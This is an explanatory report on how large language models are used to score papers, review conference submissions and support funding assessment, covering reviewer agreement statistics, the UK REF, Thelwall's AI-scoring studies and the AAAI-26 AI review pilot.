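# Research assessment by AI at scale: effects on peer review, scientific writing and funding

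## How research is assessed, and where language models come in

Research assessment is any judgement of research quality that decides what is published, which projects are funded, whom universities hire and promote, or how institutions are ranked. Researchers do most of this judging themselves, by reading one another's work. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, they have also been able to use large language models (LLMs), AI systems that read and write text. LLMs now score published papers, write reviews of submitted ones, and help people prepare and sift grant applications. Their effects depend largely on how assessment worked before, and it worked less well than outsiders tend to assume.

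### Before publication, before funding, after publication

In peer review, researchers judge papers and grant applications by others in their field. Journals and the big computer science conferences use it to decide what to publish, and a paper at one of these conferences counts for about as much as a journal article does in other fields. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, describe the 2021 process at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Nearly every submission had at least three reviews after about ten weeks. Authors then had a week to reply, the reviewers discussed the paper, and an area chair (a more senior researcher overseeing a batch of papers) recommended acceptance or rejection. More than 8,000 unpaid reviewers assessed 9,122 submissions, and the conference accepted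 about a quarter.

Grant panels have a harder job, because they assess research that has not been done yet. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied four Norwegian funders whose reviewers score each application from 1 to 7. Since 2019, three of the four have all used the criteria of excellence, impact and implementation. Far larger sums depend on this kind of review at the US National Institutes of Health, which invest around $50 billion a year in health research, about 80% of it through competitive grants.

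Research is also assessed after publication. Committees compare candidates for jobs and promotions, and in many countries the state runs periodic assessments. In *Can national research assessment systems survive the AI storm?*, Rushforth, Wouters and Waltman sort these national assessments into broad types. Some governments tie funding directly to the number of publications in listed journals. In the United Kingdom and Italy, expert panels judge the work. In the Netherlands, panels meet departments in person, and their assessments serve mainly as advice.

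### What the REF takes and what it pays for

Britain's Research Excellence Framework (REF) shows what expert review at national scale involves. In REF 2021, 157 institutions submitted 185,594 research outputs, from journal articles to software and performances, in 34 subject areas (*Guide to the REF results*, 2022). According to Thelwall's *Research quality evaluation by AI in the era of large language models* (2025), 1,120 experts, mainly senior professors, spent a year assessing them. That is about 166 outputs per expert, even if each output had only one reader. Expert panels graded each output from one star (nationally recognised) to four stars (world-leading), with an unclassified grade below. Outputs made up 60% of a department's result, effects outside academia 25% and the research environment 15%.

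REF results influence block grants, public research money that a university receives as a lump sum rather than for a single project. The team running the next round says the results inform around £2 billion of funding a year (REF 2029, 2026). In England alone, about £1.3 billion a year depends on the volume and quality of research as measured by the REF, according to *QR funding and the REF*, an explainer from UKRI, the national research funder. The 2021 results began to affect grants in 2022–23 and will continue to do so until 2029.

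Small differences in grade have a large effect on how this money is divided. In the formula for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, four-star work counts four times as much as three-star work, and anything at two stars or below counts for nothing, according to Times Higher Education's *REF 2021*. If a department has 15% of its work at four stars, 35% at three and the rest lower, the four-star work brings in 60 units of funding (15 × 4), the three-star work brings in 35, and the rest brings in nothing. Less than a sixth of the work therefore attracts 63% of the money. An assessor who can spot weak papers but cannot tell three stars from four is no use for dividing this money.

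The exercise is also expensive. REF 2021 cost an estimated £471 million, according to UKRI's *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published*. Of that, £430 million was spent by universities on preparing their submissions, and £24 million was the cost of the panel members' work. An AI system that did all of the panels' work would therefore affect about a twentieth of the total cost, unless universities also used it to choose and prepare their submissions.

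### What quality means, and how far reviewers agree

The REF judges outputs on rigour, originality and significance, and Thelwall notes that most guidelines for reviewers elsewhere include the same three criteria. Rigour is how far the authors have reduced the chance that their findings are false, for instance through a suitable design and the right statistics. Originality is how new the topic, methods or findings are. Significance is what the work will do for science or society, so judging it involves guessing the future. Nobody can look up the true value of any of these afterwards. Judgements also depend on the reader, since a specialist will tend to ask what a paper contributes to their speciality, while a REF assessor from the wider field may care only whether the paper matters outside that speciality.

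Reviewers can disagree without anyone having been careless, and they disagree a lot. The best evidence comes from an experiment that Beygelzimer and colleagues ran at NeurIPS in 2021. They picked a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees, without telling the committees. On the 882 papers still under consideration when the first reviews came out, the committees reached opposite decisions in 23.0% of cases. If each committee had accepted 22.7% of papers by lottery, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The committees would have agreed on even fewer of the accepted papers if the conference had been more selective. If it had taken only the papers chosen for talks or special mention, the other committee would have turned down 88.8% of one committee's picks.

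*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) provides a plainer measure of reviewer agreement, based on 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. If one reviewer scores paper A above paper B, a different reviewer puts them in the same order 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

For grants the usual statistic is reliability: the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications themselves and not from who happened to read them. It runs from 0 to 1, and 0.75 is a common threshold for "good". Hesselberg and colleagues, working from 89,284 reviews, found a reliability of between 0.18 and 0.29 for a single review, depending on the funder. (For journals, Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, had pooled 48 older studies and arrived at 0.34.) Averaging several reviews helps. If one review has reliability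 *r*, the mean of *k* reviews has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

which statisticians call the Spearman–Brown formula. With the three to five reviews that Norwegian applications typically got, reliability rises to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75 the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers for every application.

The formula assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If they all make the same mistakes on the same applications (correlated errors), adding more reviewers helps little. This problem is minor for human panels but central for LLMs, because a model can supply thirty more opinions at almost no cost.

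Hesselberg and colleagues found that stable habits of individual reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, while 24.1% was associated with the particular application and more than half had no identifiable source. A funder therefore probably couldn't solve the problem by retraining or dropping a few harsh or erratic reviewers. Reviewers whom funders had hand-picked for their expertise disagreed somewhat more than ordinary panel members did, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers point out that some disagreement is healthy, because reviewers who always agree may be too alike to catch what the others miss.

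Researchers usually check an AI score by comparing it with human scores. Because these figures show that reviewers agree poorly with one another, no score can agree closely with theirs. A model that matches a single reviewer only modestly may be doing as well as a second reviewer would, or it may have learnt only what reviewers tend to like. Researchers cannot tell which from the comparison alone.

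### Citation counts and the reaction against them

Reading papers is slow, so long before LLMs, universities and governments turned to bibliometric indicators, numbers that use citations as a sign of research quality. The simplest is the number of later papers that cite an article. Another is the journal impact factor, roughly the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles, which committees often use to judge any article in that journal.

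Besides being cheap, citation counts were attractive because they sum up the decisions of many expert authors, whereas a panel offers the opinions of two or three. Some specialists in research evaluation still think them the better evidence for that reason. Thelwall reports weak to moderate associations between citation counts and expert judgements in the health, life and physical sciences and in economics. In the arts and humanities the association is close to zero. Citations also take two or three years to accumulate, and they reflect scholarly influence much more directly than rigour or benefit to society. Some papers cite a study only to attack it. Quirks like that tend to cancel out across a large set of articles but can make the count for a single article badly misleading.

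Using citation indicators to hand out rewards caused a more serious problem, usually by subtly changing what researchers choose to work on. Thelwall argues that the indicators can push researchers to chase citations instead of quality, for example by introducing a new method, which other scholars will cite, when they might have tested whether an existing method helps the people meant to use it. The indicators also draw authors towards journals with high impact factors and the type of research those journals publish. Outright cheating, such as rings of authors who cite one another, does occur but has been a serious worry mainly in journal rankings.

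Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. A citation count is some indication of influence as long as researchers cite what they used. Once their careers depend on the count, they look for the easiest way to raise it, which is seldom to do better research.

A reform movement, often called responsible metrics, emerged in response. Its main texts and bodies are the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), the Leiden Manifesto (2015), the independent UK metrics review The Metric Tide (2015), and the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA). Thelwall reads DORA as a response to the overvaluing of particular journals, above all in biomedicine. By his account, all four put expert judgement first and allow indicators to support it. The Leiden Manifesto and The Metric Tide add that assessment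 designers should consider how an assessment will change the behaviour of the people being assessed. Expert review does well on that test, because the surest way for researchers to satisfy a panel looking for rigour, originality and significance is to produce work with those qualities.

However, Rushforth and colleagues, who work in research evaluation, warn that calls for fewer metrics and more peer review could add to the load on an already overloaded system.

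### More papers than reviewers

The strain is easiest to see at AI conferences, which publish their numbers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) drew more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, up from about 15,000 the year before. Those 30,000 were abstracts. Nearly 26,000 full papers followed, and each got at least two human reviews, according to the programme chairs, Jenkins and Taylor, in *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (2026). To handle them, the organisers recruited a committee of over 28,000 people, nearly three times as many as the year before. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 19,525 submissions for 2026, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews. Submissions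 to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

Journals are also receiving more submissions. Rushforth and colleagues cite a 33% rise between 2025 and 2026 in articles submitted through ScholarOne, a system for handling journal manuscripts. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, describes a journal that rejected a paper without review because it had no reviewing capacity left. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for another journal in the preceding six months. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of this work, nearly always without pay.

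The evidence so far does not show that decisions have become more random as submissions have grown. Duplicate-committee experiments at NeurIPS found 25.9% disagreement in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021, although submissions had grown more than fivefold in between. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses public scores to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed at ICLR in each year from 2017 to 2025. The estimates lie between 20% and 25%, with no robust trend, and are probably somewhat too low given how the method performed against the 2021 experiment. The study does not cover the 2026 round, which had about two thirds more submissions than 2025. For now, the case for help from AI rests more on reviewers' time than on any proven decline in the consistency of their decisions.

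### AI scores and AI reviews

Before ChatGPT, the UK funding bodies had already commissioned a study of whether machine learning could streamline research assessment, which Jisc's *Evaluating research assessment* lists alongside their review of metrics. Systems of that generation learnt from citation data, the number of authors and words in abstracts, and Thelwall reports that they never graded more than 75% of articles correctly on the REF's four-point scale. They also needed thousands of human grades to learn from, whereas an LLM needs only a definition of quality and the paper it is asked to grade.

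A language model can assess a paper by giving it a score or writing a review. An AI score is a number for quality. In tests with ChatGPT 4o, a 2024 model, Thelwall got better results by submitting only the title and abstract, thirty times, and averaging the scores. An AI review is a written critique, with or without a score. At AAAI-26, in autumn 2025, Biswas and colleagues had a frontier model of the time review each of 22,977 papers. Each review gave a synopsis, strengths and weaknesses, but no score or recommendation. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. For its 2027 conference, AAAI again plans one AI review per paper in the first phase, alongside two other reviews, and describes the AI review as "non-decisional".

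Errors in scores are harder to detect than errors in written reviews. An administrator can sort a thousand papers by score, or put the scores into a funding formula, without opening a single paper, and an error then leaves no trace. A review makes claims about a particular paper, such as that a proof has a gap or a comparison is missing, and a reader with enough time can check them. But reviewers are short of time, and in practice a written review may work like a score if a tired area chair takes in only its tone.

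There are three main views on how to use these tools. Some people would use AI scores as supporting indicators, as citation counts are used now, once researchers know enough about the scores' biases. Others would add AI reviews to peer review, alongside human reviews. A third group would leave judgement to people and limit AI to tasks that do not decide anything.

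## The case for AI scores as an indicator of research quality

Mike Thelwall, who studies research evaluation at the University of Sheffield, is the main advocate of AI scores as an indicator. He would have experts continue to judge research and use AI scores alongside their judgement, as citation counts are used now. He argues that the scores already equal or beat citation counts on most technical grounds, but in 2025 he still saw "too many unknowns yet to use them in any important context". If researchers learn enough about the scores' biases and how authors might game them, he would try them in minor roles first. If that went well, they could replace citation counts, for example in the information given to REF panels.

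An indicator of research quality, such as a citation count, only has to rise and fall with quality across many papers. So Thelwall has to show that AI scores rank papers roughly as experts would, and at least as well as citations do, but not that a model understands what it reads.

### How a model scores a paper

The method has barely changed since 2024. An evaluator first gives the model standing instructions, which Thelwall takes almost word for word from the REF's guidance to its own assessors. They tell the model that it is an academic expert, define originality, significance and rigour, and describe the four star levels. The evaluator then sends the request "Score this article", followed by the title and abstract or the full text. The model writes a report of several paragraphs, nearly always with an overall score or a score for each criterion, and a simple program extracts the number.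 The evaluator repeats the request, between five and thirty times in most studies, and averages the results.

Averaging scores from repeated runs helps because a model's output is partly random. Suppose one paper gets three stars in 27 of 30 runs and four stars in the other three, while another gets three stars in 15 runs and four in 15. A single run for each paper would give both three stars nearly half the time. The averages, 3.1 and 3.5, show that the model tends to grade the second paper higher.

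The last step is to turn the averages into ranks. Models seldom give low grades, so the scores bunch around three stars. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* that a score of 3.05 is almost useless until the evaluator knows where it places the paper within its set. For the same reason, most of these studies report how well the model's ranking matches the experts' ranking rather than how often the model gives the right grade.

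Thelwall first tried this in 2024 on 51 of his own articles in library and information science, which he had graded himself. He uploaded the full documents to ChatGPT 4o. The scores from one run correlated at 0.20 with his own, and the average of 15 runs correlated at 0.51. When he submitted only the titles and abstracts and averaged 30 runs, the correlation was 0.67. Titles alone gave a lower correlation. These results set the pattern for later studies, although they come from one judge in one field and newer models have since overtaken ChatGPT 4o.

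### What averaging can and cannot do

How much averaging helps depends on how closely the runs agree with one another. Let *r*₁ be the correlation of a single run with the human scores, and *ρ* the correlation between any two runs. Averaging *k* runs keeps what the runs have in common and shrinks the rest, so the variance of the average is (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)/*k* times the variance of one run. The covariance with the human scores stays the same. The correlation with the human scores therefore rises to

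*r*ₖ = *r*₁ × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)).

Thelwall's first two figures illustrate this. A rise in correlation from 0.20 with one run to 0.51 with 15 implies a *ρ* of about 0.09, so two runs on the same papers would hardly agree. Five runs would give a correlation of 0.38, and thirty would give 0.57. With more runs, the correlation would approach a limit of *r*₁/√*ρ*, about 0.65. These estimates are too uncertain to rely on, because with only 51 papers, chance could shift a correlation of 0.20 by more than 0.2 in either direction. If the true correlation for a single run were 0.30, *ρ* would be 0.30 and the limit would be 0.55.

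Averaging repeated scores improves accuracy only up to a point, because it removes random noise but not errors that the runs share. A model that overrates papers with long abstracts does so in every run, so even a very stable average may reflect this bias rather than research quality.

Averaging scores from repeated runs seems to help with many models. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (Thelwall and Mohammadi, 2025) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on the titles and abstracts of 2,780 health and life science papers. The average of five runs beat a single run in all 16 comparisons. Models that reason step by step before answering had no clear advantage, although they took five to ten times as long. Thelwall and Mohammadi suggest that an abstract may contain too little to reason about.

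However, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, found that averaging ten runs brought only marginal or inconsistent gains. They had set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Runs at that setting are nearly identical, so *ρ* is close to 1 and the formula predicts almost no gain. This probably explains the result, though Wu and colleagues point to differences in the task. Other researchers have tried to make the runs more varied. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) describes rewording the request to ask the model to "assess", "grade" or "score" the article, which helps only sometimes.

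### AI scores against citations

A test on 51 papers from one field could not show whether the method works in others. Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, tested it in all 34 subject areas of REF 2021, using ChatGPT 4o-mini, a cheaper model. The REF had deleted the scores of individual articles, so they gave each article its department's average score. They sampled up to 200 articles per field, half from the highest-scoring departments and half from the lowest.

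The correlations were positive in every field except clinical medicine (−0.15). Thelwall describes them as mostly weak in the arts and humanities (0.05 to 0.3), moderate in the social sciences, and strong in engineering and the health and physical sciences (0.5 to 0.8). He at first suspected that the clinical medicine result was due to the style of clinical abstracts, which tend to report facts without explaining why they matter. When he and two colleagues later scored 9,872 articles in the field, they found a weak positive correlation and attributed the earlier result to the unusual specialities of the few departments in that sample.

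*In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations* (Thelwall, 2025) is the largest comparison of AI scores with citations so far. Thelwall had ChatGPT 4o score the titles and abstracts of 107,212 REF articles five times each, leaving out only articles with the shortest abstracts, and averaged the results. The ChatGPT scores correlated more strongly with departmental scores in 26 of the 34 fields than citations counted in early 2021, while the REF panels were at work. They did so in 21 fields when citations were counted in December 2024, after nearly all the articles had had at least four years to collect them. Many of these leads were small. ChatGPT was clearly ahead in nine fields, including psychology and the biological sciences, and citations were clearly ahead only in physics.

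For all the articles together, the correlation was 0.42 for ChatGPT and 0.22 for citations. This gap may overstate ChatGPT's advantage, because Thelwall adjusted the citation rates for differences between fields but not the ChatGPT scores. Only ChatGPT's correlation could be raised by higher scores in fields that the REF panels also rated more highly, so the field-by-field count is the fairer comparison.

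Departmental averages also cause problems because they give a department's best and worst articles the same value, so even perfectly accurate scores could not reach a correlation of 1. Thelwall once had access to the individual REF scores and could calculate the highest possible correlation for each field. In one field ChatGPT exceeded it, which should be impossible if its scores reflected only the quality of each article, so they must also have reflected some difference between whole departments. Thelwall suggests that some strong departments may specialise in subjects that ChatGPT scores highly whatever the quality of the article. The results are therefore a better test of whether AI scores can tell strong departments from weak ones than of whether they can rank the papers within a department.

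The method is cheap. The queries for the whole study cost about $3,000, or three cents an article for five runs on each of two models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave a $2,000 grant towards this cost. ChatGPT 4o-mini did almost as well as ChatGPT 4o for a tenth of the price, and the two together did better than either alone (0.44). By October 2026, Kousha and Thelwall were averaging scores from those two models and the newer ChatGPT 5 mini (*Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, 2026).

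### Tests against experts' own scores

Expert scores for individual papers are a better test, especially if they are private, because then no model can have seen them. Langfeldt and colleagues obtained ratings of 58 articles from Sheffield's information school, which had graded its staff's papers while choosing what to submit to the next REF. In March 2025 they ran ChatGPT 4o, ChatGPT 4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 30 times on each article. The ChatGPT scores correlated moderately with the school's ratings, and Gemini's correlated more weakly. Giving the models the full text did not clearly help.

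The models hardly used the lower half of the scale. When Gemini read the articles as PDFs, it gave three stars in 95% of 1,740 runs. ChatGPT 4o, reading the full text, gave average scores of 3.03, 3.10 and 3.17 to the three papers the school had put in its lowest band. It also gave 3.17 to one paper in the top band. In one case the school's reviewers thought the results might be useful where the study took place but not beyond, while Gemini praised the study's "international excellence". Langfeldt and colleagues suspect that the models accept a paper's claims about the importance of its topic, whereas reviewers know what researchers in their field consider important.

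Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, similarly found that models identified the strengths but missed many of the weaknesses of 98 health research outputs, which two to four specialists had reviewed privately. In their main tests, the models, Llama 3.1 and Falcon 3 (both from 2024), gave the experts' grade between 45% and 64% of the time, which is unimpressive for a set in which most papers were close to three stars. When a model scored a paper too low, its review covered the experts' reasons for a higher grade at about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it scored a paper too high, its review covered the experts' reasons for a lower grade at only about 0.2.

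Wu and colleagues tested newer models, up to GPT-5, on abstracts from H1 Connect, a website where biomedical experts recommend papers. The first task was to distinguish papers recommended by at least three experts from unrecommended papers in the same journal issues. GPT-5 was right 69% of the time without examples to learn from, compared with 53% for always answering "recommended". ChatGPT 4o-mini reached 84% after the researchers trained it on 7,625 labelled papers. The second task was to identify whether an expert had rated a paper good, very good or exceptional. GPT-5 was right only 39% of the time and the trained model only 46%, compared with 33% for guessing.

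Part of that shortfall comes from the expert ratings, because only one expert rated each paper in the second task. If these ratings are about as reliable as typical journal reviews (0.34 in the studies that Bornmann and colleagues pooled), even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with them at only √0.34, or 0.58. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.24, or 0.29 with a few examples in the prompt, so much of the shortfall is probably due to GPT-5.

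This matters for any use of AI scores in the REF, where most of the money depends on the line between three and four stars. The case for AI scores still depends heavily on one research group. Thelwall is a co-author of the Langfeldt study, and Preiss and Yang work in his school. Wu and colleagues, based in Sydney and at the Max Planck Society in Germany, are the most independent of the three groups, and they conclude that the models could help with coarse screening but should not yet replace experts.

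Langfeldt and colleagues suggest two modest uses for ChatGPT's scores. A department that has to choose among papers its reviewers rated equally could start with those that ChatGPT scored highest, which would save time. It could also ask for another human opinion when the reviewers and the model disagree sharply, though this would take extra time. Neither use would leave a decision to the model.

### What the scores would add

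Speed is probably the best practical argument for AI scores. The papers that a hiring committee or a REF panel most needs help with are often too new to have many citations, but a model can score a paper on the day it appears. Thelwall (2026), in *Large language models and responsible research evaluation*, points out that the average AI score of a journal's articles could cover the latest year, whereas citation-based journal rankings have to use older articles. This average might also be fairer to journals cited mostly by publications that the citation databases leave out.

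Thelwall also claims, correctly, that AI scores work in more fields than citation counts do. In the arts and humanities, however, citation counts are almost useless as an indicator of quality, so AI scores can improve on them and still be poor indicators. The AI scores there are mostly weak, and in classics the large 2025 study found a slightly negative correlation for ChatGPT 4o. An English department might reasonably decide to use neither AI scores nor citation counts.

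A third claim is that AI scores can cover more aspects of quality than citations, which mainly reflect scholarly influence. A prompt can direct a model to assess rigour, originality or benefit to society. Thelwall reports moderately strong correlations between AI and expert scores for the case studies in which UK universities describe their effects outside academia. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd, 2025) applied AI scoring to the research environments that universities describe in their REF submissions. *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026) compared AI scores for biotechnology papers with later citations in patents, and warned against treating the scores as precise forecasts for single papers.

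A model that is asked to score rigour may not be able to judge it, though. The large sets of expert scores combine all the criteria into one grade, so nobody can check at scale whether a model's originality score reflects originality or just general quality. Thelwall himself doubts that models can assess the rigour of a mathematical proof or the details of a statistical method.

### Guesswork, hidden knowledge and opacity

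Thelwall accepts the most basic objection, that the models are guessing. If a model does as well with an abstract as with the whole paper, its score cannot depend much on checking the methods. He replies that citation counts do not measure quality either, and that a guess is still an indicator if it ranks papers usefully. He thinks evaluators should remind experts that the scores are guesses, because the accompanying reports sound so plausible. Some of these reports are plainly wrong. Langfeldt and colleagues found that ChatGPT criticised a study for not giving details of its sample and data coding, although the full article, which ChatGPT had not seen, gave them.

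This reply works only if abstracts are honest. Since titles alone gave worse results, Thelwall thinks the model mostly interprets what authors say about their own originality, significance and rigour. Kousha and Thelwall note that a model can detect a claim of originality in an abstract but cannot verify it. Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that abstracts may work as well as they do because peer reviewers have already checked the claims in them. If so, part of the accuracy of AI scores comes from the journals' reviewers, and the scores should be less accurate for preprints and for journals with lax reviewing. Thelwall also predicts that authors will overclaim in their abstracts if the scores come to matter.

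The finding that full text adds little may be out of date. It comes mainly from tests of models from 2024 and early 2025, and Langfeldt and colleagues mention that such models can struggle to find relevant information in long documents. A frontier model from late 2026 may well get more out of a complete paper, though somebody needs to test this. If it does, that would weaken the criticism that AI scores are guesswork.

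Another worry about the REF studies is that ChatGPT may have recognised which department an article came from and graded it using the department's public scores. Thelwall called this the main limitation of the 2025 study, but he thinks it unlikely because the model would have had to connect a title to a department through one spreadsheet and then connect the department to its results through a separate website. The reports he read never mentioned authors, journals or universities. Later evidence supports him. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT can rarely name an article's department, or even its journal, from the title and abstract. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that models often got an article's journal wrong when they named one. The positive correlations with Sheffield's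 private ratings are also evidence that the scores don't depend on public results. None of this rules out the possibility that a model picks up the topics or writing style of successful departments without knowing which departments they are.

The objection that AI scores are opaque is harder to answer. Anyone can look up and dispute the citations to an article, but even someone with full access to a model could not explain why it gave an article 3.2 and not 3.4. Thelwall replies that nobody can observe a reviewer's thinking either, and that evaluators who use a downloadable model can at least let others repeat the calculation. But a reviewer can answer a question about a particular judgement, for example by saying that the control group was too small. The models' explanations are much less specific. Langfeldt and colleagues found the same stock phrases across articles, such as "internationally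 excellent", and even a paper with the top score came with suggestions for making it more rigorous.

Thelwall conceded in 2025 that little was known about the biases of AI scores, whereas researchers had studied bias in citations for decades. He could point only to signs that the scores vary with an article's age, field and abstract length. Later studies, which Kousha and Thelwall review, suggest that they also vary with the article's topic and its first author's gender, among other things. Some of these differences may reflect real differences in quality. Thelwall wants researchers to look for the most worrying biases before anybody relies on the scores.

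### Extending the Leiden Manifesto

In 2026 Thelwall concluded that all ten principles of the Leiden Manifesto apply to AI scores. The first, that numbers should support expert judgement, applies unchanged, as does the warning against false precision. He is especially wary of scores for individual job candidates, because few hiring committees would know how to average and rank them properly, and some would take a single score seriously. He considers AI scores more of a threat than a benefit in hiring at present.

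Some of the principles need new practices. To let the people under assessment check the results, evaluators should publish the exact model and version, the prompts, any special settings and the random seed, a number that makes it possible to reproduce a run. They should also retest the scores whenever a new model comes out, which now happens several times a year. AI may protect locally relevant research, another of the principles, better than citations do. Work on one country's laws has fewer potential readers, and so fewer potential citations, than work on international law. An evaluator can tell a model to value both equally, and some small-scale evidence suggests that such instructions work.

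The scores also go out of date as new models are released. *Responsible Uses of Large Language Models for Research Evaluation* (Thelwall, 2025), a conference version of the argument, imagines an author with 20 excellent papers according to one model and only five according to the next year's. Thelwall proposed that evaluators should have to consider this, but dropped the idea from the 2026 list of principles because most formal exercises assess a paper only once. That is true of the REF, but a researcher who applies for several jobs over a few years could have the same papers scored by different models.

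He added two principles of his own. One is to comply with copyright law, which is difficult because many publishers restrict what AI systems may do with their articles, and copyright exceptions differ between countries. In the UK, an exception for non-commercial research may cover an assessment if it counts as research, but the exception does not cover commercial work.

The case for AI scores also depends on weighing costs against benefits. Thelwall thinks the REF's cost, about £7,000 for each researcher assessed, is reasonable given how much money depends on it. Few other exercises could justify that cost. A country with a small research system may have to pay reviewers from abroad, who know less about local conditions. Thelwall argues that for minor assessments, or where money is short, insisting on the best method could be irresponsible. AI scores would save the most in such places, but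 there is little evidence to support using them there. His large tests used articles from British institutions, and he warns that models might need radically different instructions to reflect ideas of research quality in the Global South, and might be unable to follow them.

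## The case for AI reviews in peer review

Most advocates of AI reviews want to use them alongside human ones, so their case does not require a model to match the best human reviewers. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues argue in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* that AI should be compared with peer review as it is, not with an ideal version of it. They describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers planted eight weaknesses in a manuscript. The average reviewer found two, and 16% of reviewers found none. Later attempts to train reviewers helped only a little, and the improvement did not last. A cheap AI review might therefore be worth adding even if it misses a lot, provided it catches some of what the human reviewers miss.

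### One AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The largest test so far was the AAAI-26 pilot. Every main-track paper that reached full review received an AI review without a score or recommendation. The organisers labelled these reviews as AI-written and replaced no human reviewers. Senior committee members could consider the AI review when deciding which papers advanced to a second phase, where authors could reply to it. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, covered the cost.

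Simply asking a model for a review tends to produce a poor one, so Biswas and colleagues built a system that used OpenAI's GPT-5 in a series of steps. A separate program first converted each PDF into text with the equations and tables written out, because the model had misread them in early trials. GPT-5 then examined the paper in five stages, covering its story (whether the evidence supports the main claim), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to test calculations and search the web for published work to compare with the paper. It then combined its findings into a draft, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and wrote a final version. Another model checked for problems such as offensive language, signs of bias and clues to the authors' identity, and the organisers inspected whatever it flagged.

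The AI reviews contained almost no invented references, a well-known fault of earlier models. The organisers checked 1,356 references in 100 randomly chosen reviews and found one mistake, a real paper credited to the wrong venue.

The organisers also invited authors and committee members to rate individual human and AI reviews by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. On average, respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest lead was for identifying technical errors (+0.67), followed by raising points the respondent had not considered (+0.61), suggesting improvements to the presentation (+0.54) and the research design (+0.49), and thoroughness (+0.48). Respondents rated the AI reviews worse for overemphasising minor issues (−0.38), making technical errors (−0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions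 (−0.11).

People chose whether to respond, and they knew which reviews were AI-generated. By Verma's count, the submissions had 75,000 authors, but authors sent only 3,075 responses, so people with strong feelings about AI may well have been overrepresented.

The two sets of ratings also came from different mixes of people. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and committee members supplied the rest. If committee members give higher marks than authors, who are reading criticism of their own work, the mix alone favors the AI reviews. Suppose authors gave every review 0 for thoroughness and committee members gave every review 1. The AI reviews would average 0.71 and the human reviews 0.35, even though neither group rated the two kinds of review differently. The pooled figures are therefore less exact than they look, but the mix cannot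 explain the whole result, because Biswas and colleagues also compared the ratings within each group and found that authors had the stronger preference for AI reviews.

The committee members' other answers suggest that the AI and human reviewers noticed different things. Of those who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. Nobody has checked whether those changes were for the better, so it is unclear whether 13.8% is a good result. Among authors, 34.4% said the AI review had raised important points that the human reviews had left out, and 37.6% said it had not.

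Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. In written comments, respondents most often complained that the reviews judged novelty and importance badly. Some also said the reviews dwelt on minor faults and were too long. These complaints are good reasons to keep the human reviewers, and the organisers had not proposed to remove them.

### Planted errors

Opinions about reviews are weak evidence that the reviews are right, so Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on papers with known errors. They used a newer model, GPT-5.4, to plant errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference, producing 783 altered papers with one planted error each. The AAAI system found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt asking for a review.

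The system did best on errors of correctness (76%) and evaluation (75%), and worst on errors concerning a paper's significance (45%). The stage that looked specifically at significance had found 53% of the significance errors, so the final review left out some that had already been found. Survey respondents had similarly complained that the reviews did not put the important points first.

The system's 64% should not be compared with the two in eight errors that reviewers found in 1998, because no human reviewers took this test. A model also planted the errors and judged whether each review had caught them, and models may be good at spotting the kinds of error that models generate. The test doesn't penalize false alarms either, so a review can raise its chance of a high score by listing more faults. The gap between the full system and the single prompt is firmer evidence, because both reviewed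 the same altered papers. It suggests that a study of AI reviews can get much worse results just by using a poor method to generate them.

### AI reviews against paid experts

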